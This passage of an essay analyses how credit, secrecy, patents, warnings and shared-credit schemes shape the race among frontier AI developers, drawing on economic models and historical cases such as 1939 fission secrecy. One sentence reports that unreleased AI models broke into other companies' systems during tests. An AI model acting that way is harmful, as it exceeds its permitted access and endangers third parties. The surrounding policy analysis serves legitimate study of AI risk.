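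Money still mattered. The day after OpenAI launched, it raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each because DeepMind was planning large counteroffers. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). If that was true, few of them were leaving to publish more, even though OpenAI didn't encourage papers. But researchers who cared most about publishing might never have joined. Sutskever believed openness helped recruitment, which suggests at least some candidates did care about publishing. The company's first offers also included paid trips to conferences for staff presenting their work.

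Recruits may also choose a company for its reputation for safety, as Coxon did when joining Anthropic earlier in 2026. Morningstar calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, and the company's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business. A reputation for safety gives a company a reason to test thoroughly, at least where others can see whether it does. The State of AI argues that warning about AI had let Anthropic stand out from its rivals with unusually little sacrifice, since it could continue to build AI.

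Researchers don't necessarily decide how fast their company moves or when it announces a result. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge had to ask Amodei whether he could announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

### A famous proof the day after a listing

Alpöge said he found the proof late on Sunday 15 November. Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, and he announced the proof the next day. The listing raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

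The dates don't fit a publicity campaign especially well. Anthropic had already sold its new shares by Friday, so the announcement came too late to raise their price. Companies also have legal reasons to be careful about what they announce just before a listing. Alpöge's message suggests that the listing affected when he could publish, but it isn't evidence of why he or Anthropic wanted a proof. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment on the proof.

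If the listing did delay the announcement, Anthropic put a legal or financial concern ahead of priority, though only for a few days and with a small risk that somebody else would publish first.

The share price doesn't settle the matter either. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, notes that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day, before the announcement. By the following Tuesday they had fallen as low as $76, below the offer price of $83. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, attributes the fall partly to a scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and to worries about spending on data centres. The proof might have impressed investors, but not enough to outweigh the bad news, or it might not have mattered to them at all.

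### How large a cause is credit?

The best argument for treating credit as a minor cause of racing is that frontier developers would have nearly as much reason to hurry without it. OpenAI's founders were afraid of what Google would do with AGI, and they would have been just as afraid if nobody could find out who had built it. They then needed billions of dollars, which they could get only by promising investors a return. Anthropic expects to lose customers if its rivals improve their models faster. When staff complain about haste, they usually blame competition or profit.

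The sums involved support this argument. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The several million dollars that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem would be less than a ten-thousandth of those commitments. Companies seem willing to spend far more on products than on credit.

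Those comparisons leave out what credit helps a company obtain. Musk wanted an early success because it would attract researchers, and the first item on Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed was to have the best AI results each year. Better researchers produce better models, which attract more customers and investors, so some of companies' product revenue is indirectly a reward for credit.

Credit would matter most to a new, little-known company, as OpenAI was in 2016. Its founders needed to prove they were serious before they could raise much money, while Google already had plenty of money and talent. Anthropic had much less need to make itself known in November 2026. But established companies still compete for a few exceptional researchers, who may move to whichever laboratory seems to be ahead.

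Some leaders may also want recognition for its own sake. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. This is their account of a bitter negotiation, and being known to be in charge isn't the same as getting credit for a discovery. Still, when one person can set a company's pace, that person's vanity can have a large effect on it, even if the company's budget doesn't show it.

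Credit may also become more important if the best models prove too dangerous to sell. Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies had already used unreleased models to produce celebrated proofs, and unreleased models had caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents. A company that kept its best model off the market would lose sales but could still win acclaim with it, which would give it some reason to train a stronger one. But it could also use the model to write code and do research, so continued training would not prove that credit was the motive.

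## Do patents, trade secrets and withheld findings speed the race?

Frontier developers publish proofs and benchmark scores but keep much of what they know about building models to themselves. How they protect that knowledge affects how much they gain from being first and how much their rivals know about the state of the race.

### Patents without a patent race

Patents seem to play a small part in the race. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its researchers published the design in 2017 and competitors have built on it since. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* think AI technologies have relatively little intellectual-property protection, which is one reason companies sue over trade secrets instead.

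Besides requiring disclosure, patents suit the industry badly because they often take years to obtain, by which time the method may be obsolete. The patent owner may also never find out if a rival uses the method to train a model in a private data centre.

Frontier AI developers are racing for a head start rather than an exclusive right. A developer that trains an equally good model three months after its rival can still sell it, and may overtake the rival with the next one. Economists' models of patent races usually assume that the winner can shut everybody else out, but those in which competitors can catch up fit frontier AI better. AI companies tend to sue over what employees took with them when they left, rather than over who invented a method first, as in the CRISPR patent dispute.

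### Suing over secrets

Trade-secret law does not reward being first. A company can sue someone who steals its method, but a rival may use the same method if it works it out independently. A secret's advantage lasts only until a rival discovers the method or hires someone who knows it.

Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had obtained source code and other secrets by hiring xAI's staff. The judge dismissed that version of the complaint in February 2026. A narrower version concerned a presentation that an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to xAI, OpenAI wanted secrets about the chatbot Grok 4 because OpenAI was behind in some of the training methods Li understood.

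The judge dismissed the case for good in June, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. She ruled that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had not shown OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

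Apple sued OpenAI over hardware trade secrets in July 2026. In its complaint, Apple alleges that OpenAI recruited its employees and "extracted their knowledge" of confidential information (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*). OpenAI denied this and countersued in November, accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's plans for future devices by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denies that accusation. By OpenAI's count, 400 people have left Apple to join OpenAI (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*).

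A company can also learn from a rival's stronger model without hiring anyone, by training its own model on the rival model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in February 2026.

These leaks could slow the race by making a head start less valuable, which gives developers less reason to hurry. But they could also speed it up by keeping rivals close together, because in several of the patent-race models competitors try hardest when they are level. A developer that worries about distillation also has another reason to keep its best model private.

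Developers have become more guarded about research papers too. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. In 2025 current and former Google DeepMind researchers told reporters that the company was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

### Is it safer if rivals know where they stand?

Hiding a training method protects a developer's lead. If a developer hides its model's abilities, rivals are unsure who is leading, which could make them more or less reckless. In the AI race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race was usually more dangerous when teams knew their rivals' skill.

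Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that publicity can lead competitors to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

As in the older model, a competitor's performance is its capability minus its care, but the better performer no longer always wins. Each competitor's odds of winning are

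*e*^(*m* × lead in performance) to 1,

where *e* is about 2.718 and *m* measures decisiveness. If *m* is 6, a competitor that gives up a tenth of the maximum care raises an even chance of winning to about 65 per cent. If *m* is infinite, the slightest lead settles the race, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

In a simulation from an early draft of the paper, making capabilities public was more dangerous than keeping them secret only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, in less decisive races, competitors who could see a wide gap between them were much more careful, because cutting corners would probably not change the result. When capabilities were secret, a weak competitor never learned that it had little chance of winning, so it kept taking risks.

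The draft uses the Manhattan Project as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to wait for more calculations. The government continued partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so uncertainty about a rival can't have been the only cause of the risk-taking.

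Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. The draft suggests it will be more decisive if progress comes mostly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers still have to find the right method. If a race for credit is more decisive than a race for customers, news that a rival is close may be especially dangerous when developers are competing for credit.

The false rumour that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort fits this pattern. Accurate information might have made OpenAI less anxious or shown that the prize was still available.

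### Hidden models make restraint harder

Companies that want to slow down together need a way to know whether the others have slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm stops for good but its rival finds out only after a delay. Until the rival notices and stops too, the first firm loses ground and remains exposed to any catastrophe the rival causes. If the delay is too long, both firms may keep racing until catastrophe is certain.

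When each firm has moderate doubts about whether the other would ever stop, a small improvement in transparency can make it more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. An early stop becomes workable again only when firms notice a rival's stop quickly enough.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can restart after a pause, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. Suppose two firms are advancing only as fast as safety research allows, and each will race if it catches the other going faster. One firm can secretly speed up and gain a lead before the other finds out. If racing is twice as fast as the safe pace, a one-year delay allows a lead worth six months of racing.

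The delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to invented figures. In this example, racing raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year, and safety advances at half the racing speed. The danger is constant whenever deployed models are ahead of safety.

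| Danger of disaster per year | Longest delay at which mutual restraint can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | About 1 year |
| 6% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 8 years |
| Above 10% | Any delay |

Secrecy matters when the danger is moderate, because firms then avoid cheating for fear of starting a race. When the danger is low, each firm would rather race even if it couldn't hide its models, and when it is high enough, neither would want to cheat even if it could do so unseen.

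These figures show when restraint is possible but don't guarantee it, because racing by both firms remains a stable outcome however long the delay. The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its owner deploys it, but unreleased AI models have already broken into other companies' systems during tests. A developer can therefore endanger others before they know its system exists.

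Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator track it. A firm would then have less to gain from racing in secret, because its rival could respond sooner.

### Warnings can speed up a rival

A developer may also withhold a discovery that other people need for their own protection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company began helping defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement what the model could do. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

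Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that finds solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning leads defenders to act, but it also suggests that the lab has made progress, so a rival may start its next training run sooner. Labs with a valuable lead lose most if that happens, so they stay silent more often.

In an example with invented figures, 60 per cent of the labs that find a danger are well advanced. The rival thinks it worth speeding up only if there is at least an even chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab. If advanced labs publish 10 per cent of their findings and the others publish 15 per cent, exactly half of all warnings come from advanced labs. The rival could then go either way, and in this example it speeds up after a quarter of warnings.

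Ding's formulas imply that if the benefit of issuing a warning doubles, both kinds of lab publish twice as often. The rival speeds up after half of the warnings instead of a quarter, so it accelerates four times as often. An observer who checked only the warnings' accuracy and the kinds of lab issuing them would miss this increase.

Ding nevertheless found that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of an accident if a lab's only reason to issue them is to reduce that risk. Such a lab would keep quiet if it expected the rival's haste to do more harm than the warning prevented. Outside rewards, whether money or acclaim, could lead a lab to publish a warning that does more harm than good. A modest reward can still make sense if the lab would lose little in an accident and would otherwise say nothing.

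The argument applies only when the rival can realistically catch up. If the lab's lead is too large, a warning may persuade the rival to give up instead.

### Why scientists who want credit share

Academic scientists also compete, but most accept that they should share what they find. In a 2001 study of nearly 2,000 geneticists, 91 per cent agreed that scientists should share all their relevant data. The philosophers of science Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen have tried to explain why people who want credit for themselves would share their findings.

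Strevens treats sharing as a social contract. Each research team has some chance of making a discovery, and the first to make it gets all the credit. Information from a rival raises a team's chance of making the discovery. Strevens argues that if sharing helps the teams in much the same way, it doesn't change which team gets there first when both would have succeeded anyway.

Suppose two teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, and each gets the credit half the time if both would succeed. Receiving the other's information raises a team's chance to 70 per cent. The table shows the first team's chance of getting the credit.

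| | Rival shares | Rival keeps its findings secret |
|---|---|---|
| First team shares | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| First team keeps its findings secret | 52.5% | 37.5% |

Both teams do better if they share their findings than if neither does. But each does better still by taking the other's findings and giving nothing back, so they need a contract or a strong custom to keep them sharing. Strevens thinks they would agree to share everything because a more complicated bargain, such as exchanging equal amounts of information, would be too hard to administer.

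The argument is weaker when sharing helps one team more than the other, or when both teams expect to succeed eventually, as frontier developers may. Suppose each team has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, and the leader wins 80 per cent of the races in which both would succeed. The leader then gets the credit about 77 per cent of the time. If sharing raises each team's chance of success to 99 per cent but lets the follower catch up, so that the leader wins only 60 per cent of those races, the leader's chance of getting the credit falls to about 60 per cent. A developer that believes it is ahead would refuse to share, and the people who run AI companies probably tend to believe they are ahead.

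Heesen explains early publication without appealing to a contract. He divides a project into stages, each with a publishable result. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish the result and take the credit, or hide it to get a head start on the next stage. Heesen assumes that each stage takes a random amount of time, and that credit is proportional to difficulty or favours the earlier stages. Under those assumptions, scientists should publish each result as soon as they have it.

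Suppose two equally fast scientists are competing on a project with two equally hard stages. One finishes the first stage and can publish or hide the result, while the other always publishes immediately. If each stage earns half the credit, the leader can expect 75 per cent of the total by publishing and 62.5 per cent by hiding. If the first stage earns only a tenth of the credit, the leader can expect 55 per cent by publishing and 72.5 per cent by hiding.

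Building a powerful AI system looks more like the second case, because a company earns most of its reward when it has a finished product to sell. Heesen's argument works better for pure mathematics, where a partial result can establish someone's reputation. But the scientists in his argument don't have to decide how polished a paper should be. Publishing the Euler proof at once would have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority, but the paper would have been worse.

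### Could rivals agree to share safety findings?

Strevens's argument may work better for a narrower agreement to share only findings that make AI safer without making it more capable. A developer can give such findings to rivals without hurting its own chance of winning, so any developer that cares at all about avoiding a disaster has a reason to join. Developers could keep their other research secret, so the agreement need not speed up AI development.

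An agreement to share safety findings would be difficult because safety and capability often overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a developer may be tempted to classify its most useful findings as capability research. In Ding's model, even a bare warning can reveal progress. A developer that gets safety methods for free might also spend the money it saves on going faster. The agreement would need some way to check that members weren't withholding findings, and it could probably cover test results and software flaws more easily than training methods.

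### Who gains from disclosure

Gan found that AI labs would have no reason to race if all of them published every capability finding at once. But if only the leader publishes, a close rival may draw level, which could make both try harder. A distant rival that had little hope of competing may also decide to join the race.

The recipient may also be less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by treating safety as a weighted average of the winner's care and the loser's. Suppose the winner takes 90 per cent of the maximum care and the loser takes 30 per cent. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if only the winner's care matters, but 40 per cent if both matter equally.

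They found that, for plausible weights, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's care matters more. Losers tend to be weaker competitors, who cut more corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's care. Publishing a training method may shrink the leader's advantage, but it also makes careless rivals more capable. Revealing only how capable a model is helps those rivals much less, though it may still make them hurry.

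## Which ways of sharing credit would weaken the race?

Rivals can share credit for a result without sharing their methods. Sharing credit could weaken the race by reducing the winner's share, since effort in the split-prize contest depended on the gap between first and second place. It could also make a short head start matter less. Scientists have tried several ways of sharing credit, one of them for almost three centuries.

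### Sealed notes and digital fingerprints

Since 1735 the Academy of Sciences in Paris has accepted sealed notes. An author writes down a discovery, seals the note and leaves it with the Academy, which records the date. If somebody else later announces the same discovery, the author can ask the Academy to open the note. According to the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the purpose is to establish a discovery's date without publishing it.

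The French Academy of Sciences had received more than 18,000 sealed notes by 2012 (Pour la Science, 2013). Authors asked it to open or return only a small fraction of them, perhaps because no rival ever claimed the discoveries in the rest. The notes have had no force against patents since 1844, but the Academy still receives about 50 a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

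An author who has deposited a note can take longer over the published version, because a rival can no longer get an earlier date. But people may race to make the deposit. On 20 July 1869 Louis Pasteur read an Austrian team's new work on a silkworm disease. He hastily wrote a note and deposited it six days later to head off a dispute over priority. In 1903 and 1904 the physicist René Blondlot deposited notes before four of his 14 papers on "N-rays", a form of radiation that turned out not to exist.

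Deposits also keep knowledge from other people. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, deposited his work on random motion in February 1940 and died a few months later. Nobody opened the note until 2000, when mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer.

Today a researcher can do the same thing without an academy. Standard software called a hash function turns any document into a short string of characters, or cryptographic fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and if the function is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its fingerprint or to make another document with the same one. The researcher publishes the fingerprint somewhere that shows the date and releases the document later. Anyone can then run the same software on the document and check that it produces the published fingerprint.

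Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published a fingerprint of their Euler proof as soon as they had verified it in late August 2026, then taken the weeks they wanted to write it up. But a fingerprint would not have slowed OpenAI, which rushed before it had a proof to deposit.

The obvious way to cheat is to deposit many conflicting guesses and reveal only the one that proves correct. A public register of everyone's unopened deposits would make this embarrassing. Stopping people from depositing half-finished arguments is harder, although mathematicians could insist on a machine-checked proof.

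A recorded date also matters little if nobody uses it to decide who gets credit. The Protein Data Bank records when each team deposits its structure, but Hill and Stein counted the first team to make its structure public as the winner, and that team got more citations on average.

### How physicists kept fission quiet

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to separate credit from publication for a more urgent reason. As Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had feared for years that a nuclear chain reaction might make enormously powerful bombs possible. That January he learned that uranium atoms could split. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep such work secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!"

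On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

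The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and asked the journal to hold them. At the end of the month, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would be safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

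Joliot cabled back, "my opinion is to publish now". He disliked secrecy and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees with little standing. If other teams published and his didn't, they might get more attention, and he might then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. An American news release had already wrongly credited his team's discovery to a group in Washington.

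On 22 April *Nature* published his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The Columbia group gave up and published too.

Szilard tried again in 1940. He sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor but asked it to delay publication. Tate (1940), the journal's editor, sent him a dated notice recording the title. Fermi, under pressure from a senior colleague, withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly ruled carbon out.

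Szilard realised that a date might not satisfy young physicists, who needed publications to make their names, so he proposed supplementing their salaries to compensate.

That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee held back the sensitive ones and showed them to only a few researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

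The discoverers of plutonium kept their credit under this kind of arrangement. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters in early 1941 and that the *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946. Seaborg and one of his co-authors, Edwin McMillan, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But this was an easy test, because no rival seems to have published the discovery in the meantime.

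The journals could have recorded dates in 1939 too, but by the summer of 1940 France was falling, and Breit needed the agreement of editors and scientists in only one country. His committee also didn't slow the research itself, since the United States went on to race for a bomb in secret. AI developers could use a similar committee to stop a dangerous method from spreading while letting its discoverers keep the credit, but they might go on developing it just as fast.

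### Rewarding second place

Journals can give the runner-up more of the credit. In its editorial *The importance of being second* (2018), PLOS Biology promised to consider studies that confirm another team's recent result if researchers submit them within six months of its appearance. The editors argued that readers can have more confidence in a result that two teams find independently. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *making strides in research reporting* (2021). According to PLOS's *Complementary Research*, the policy also protects authors if a rival paper appears after they submit.

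Scoop protection raises the loser's share and makes a lead of less than six months much less valuable. Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accept a paper from a team that lost the race before submitting. Publishing in a lesser journal accounted for most of the losers' shortfall in citations. If scoop protection eliminated that part of the shortfall, effort in the split-prize contest would fall by about five sixths. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because the losing papers that already reach the winner's journal may be unusually good.

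In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated a community in which researchers' habits evolve in response to rewards. When priority was rewarded more, the simulated scientists came to use smaller samples, which made their findings less reliable. Larger rewards for second results reduced the damage. But Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* quotes Tiokhin as saying that scoop protection is "no panacea".

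Authors might submit a rough paper early to secure protection. PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* rules out "placeholder studies" and requires the second paper to be at least as rigorous as the first. A team could also start work after reading the winner's paper and claim to have started earlier, but a dated fingerprint of its data would help check that claim.

AI companies can ignore these policies because they announce results on their own websites. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, complains that this brings publicity "on market timelines", before experts can evaluate the work. It asks mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication. A company would gain less from announcing a result early if mathematicians withheld recognition until it was published in a peer-reviewed venue,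 but journalists and customers might not wait.

### Agreeing to publish together

If rivals release their results on the same day, there is no first place to compete for. Hardy (2021), in *Fear of being scooped is fuelling the replication crisis in research*, argues that back-to-back papers strengthen each other's findings and that journals are too wary of them.

Such agreements are difficult because neither side knows how close the other is to finishing. *Prisoner's science* compares the choice between contacting a rival and rushing into print to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both would do better by cooperating. A scientist who contacts a rival may have to share credit that would otherwise have gone to one team, while one who rushes into print may get no credit because the rival's paper is already awaiting publication.

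Fingerprints could make it safer for teams to talk to each other. If each team published one before their first conversation, it could later prove what it already had, and neither could pass off the other's ideas as its own. A team that broke the agreement by publishing a day early would also earn less credit, because everyone could see that both teams had finished.

An agreement to share credit has to come early to slow the research. OpenAI offered a joint release only after it thought it had a proof. By then, the offer could have spared Buckmaster and Alpöge a rushed paper, but it could not have slowed OpenAI's own work. Two companies that agree early might still hurry if they fear that a third will beat them.

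### The genome project's Bermuda rules

The Human Genome Project tried to stop its own laboratories from hoarding data. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw data online immediately, without giving anyone first use of it, and not to seek patents. Some groups worried that their funders or governments would object.

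*The Bermuda Triangle* reports that the rules called for laboratories to release any stretch of at least 1,000 DNA letters as soon as possible, which in some centres meant automatically every day. Finished sequences were to go to public databases at once. One aim was to stop the largest centres from gaining a "privileged position" in using and controlling the data.

These rules greatly reduced the value of a head start, because a laboratory had little time to exploit a sequence before everyone else could see it. They also covered unfinished data, so a laboratory could not evade them by calling its data unfinished. Shared authorship also reduced the winner's share of the credit. The project published its draft genome in 2001 in the name of an international consortium.

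The rules did not bind outsiders. Celera could use the public project's data while releasing its own more slowly, and the two still raced. Sharing within a group can therefore end the race among its members while the group still races outsiders.

AI companies could try something similar with a famous theorem by publishing partial results as they found them and putting everyone's names on the proof. But any company could still advertise that its model had done the hardest part. Applying the Bermuda rules to training methods would be riskier, because careless developers could use the methods too.

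### Prizes for care

A prize could go to the best solution submitted by a fixed deadline, rather than the first. Judges would compare the solutions for correctness, clarity and proper credit to earlier work, and finishing a month early would earn nothing extra. Winners of the million-dollar mathematics prizes must wait at least two years after publication to receive the award, but being first still matters, so the wait gives nobody a reason to go slower.

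In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman (2016) distinguish disclosing a discovery from validating it, which is when other scientists judge its accuracy and importance. They discuss the advantages of disclosing work in a preprint, which is posted before peer review, and leaving validation for later. Scientists could go further and give most of the credit at the validation stage, so that a hasty paper would establish the date of disclosure but earn little credit.

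A sponsor could pay AI developers directly for testing. In the earlier example of two labs deciding how long to test, a prize of 300 for the winner led both to stop after five months. If a sponsor also paid each lab 10 for every month of testing that outsiders had verified, both would test for ten months.

There is little evidence about how well prizes and rankings for careful testing would work. Public quality scores did not stop structural biologists from rushing. Developers might also prepare for the tests that count towards a ranking and neglect the rest. Outside testers would need to keep changing the tests and have enough access to check the companies' answers. A prize for careful testing would also have to compete for attention with news of achievements such as the proof of a famous theorem.

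### The case for rewarding the first

Weakening the priority rule could do some harm. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists working out the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, the more promising method, or build models by guesswork. If each chemist chooses the method more likely to work, they all choose crystallography, and they never find the structure if only model-building would have revealed it. A prize for the discoverer spreads them out. As more chemists use crystallography, each of them has less chance of winning with it, so some switch to models.

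In an invented example, 100 chemists choose between two methods. Crystallography has a 50 per cent chance of success if enough people try it, models have a 30 per cent chance, and at most one can succeed. If adding people soon does little to improve a method's chances, Kitcher's formulas imply that about 62 chemists would choose crystallography and 38 would choose models. The chance that somebody finds the structure would then be 79 per cent, almost as high as with the best possible split, compared with 50 per cent if everyone chose crystallography.

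The prize does not always work. If a method needs many people before it makes any progress, nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors might solve this problem by moving a whole group at once.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argues that the priority rule, which rewards only the first to succeed, directs effort especially well when later successes add little. Romero (2017) explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the rule draws more people to the most promising approaches than a scheme that rewards every approach according to its expected value. The rule's other advantage is that it encourages prompt disclosure.

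Romero objects that a second success often adds a lot, because many first results are wrong. When psychologists repeated published experiments, only about 39 per cent gave the same result. Amgen could reproduce just 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer studies, and other scientists had cited the failures about as often as the successes. The models may also be fragile. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg writes that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the models' assumptions and found quite different behaviour. Strevens himself later examined how the rule can misdirect researchers, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

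Much of Kitcher's argument would still hold if credit were split more fairly. The chemists in his example spread across different methods because each has less to gain from a crowded one, and that would still be true if two teams that finished together shared the prize. Strevens's argument is harder to reconcile with sharing, particularly in mathematics. Once a computer has checked a proof of the right statement, a second proof adds little certainty, although it may be easier to understand. The main reason to reward the runner-up in mathematics is therefore to stop people from rushing.

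### Could safety findings keep full priority?

One compromise would keep full credit for the first researcher to report a safety finding, but share credit for findings that make AI more capable. Researchers would then have good reason to report dangers quickly, and by Kitcher's reasoning, the credit might attract some of them to neglected safety problems.

Independent confirmation matters more for some safety findings than for others. One convincing report of a flaw may be enough to get it fixed, so it makes sense to reward whoever reports it first. Confirmation matters much more when a team claims that a safeguard works, and a hasty claim could persuade a company to release a dangerous model. It would be better to share credit for such claims with the people who check them.

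The overlap between safety and capability findings would cause trouble here too. In 1939 the number of neutrons per fission showed both that there was a danger and that a reactor might work. In June 1940 McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. If physicists could misjudge a finding in good faith, a company that would earn more credit for a safety finding could easily pass off a capability finding as one.

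Breit's committee had other physicists read each paper instead of relying on authors' judgement. A panel of AI experts could likewise assess whether a finding would help a rival build a stronger model. The panel could settle the clear cases, but only if companies let outsiders see their work before announcing it.

### The reward that remains

None of these schemes would reduce the commercial reward for being first. Szilard's plan would have protected Joliot's priority, but Joliot still worried about raising money for nuclear power. Scientific institutions can decide who gets credit for a discovery, but they can't stop customers from buying the first product released. If two AI companies shared credit for a theorem equally, the first to release the model that produced it could still win the customers.

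## What else could slow the race?

A limit on development speed would slow a developer whatever its motive, unlike a change in how people share credit. The prospect of paying for more of the damage its haste could cause might also slow it, whatever its motive. In the autumn of 2026, the leading American companies agreed to safety audits. Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic also called for limits on speed, but the companies had not agreed on any by early December.

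### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators would do some of the checking, and company boards would provide independent supervision. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are internal and external. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the text contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out.

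Audits could still make a developer more careful and might expose shortcuts it would otherwise hide. A company that ignored its auditors would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules later, since the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei was still asking Congress for rules two months later.

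On the day of the signing, Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may spare the company some pressure from public shareholders. But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who presumably want a return too.

### Would each side hold back if the other did?

Audits can show a developer that its rivals have slowed down, but the developer might then try to overtake them. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a model of two countries to work out when one would do this. Companies face a similar choice.

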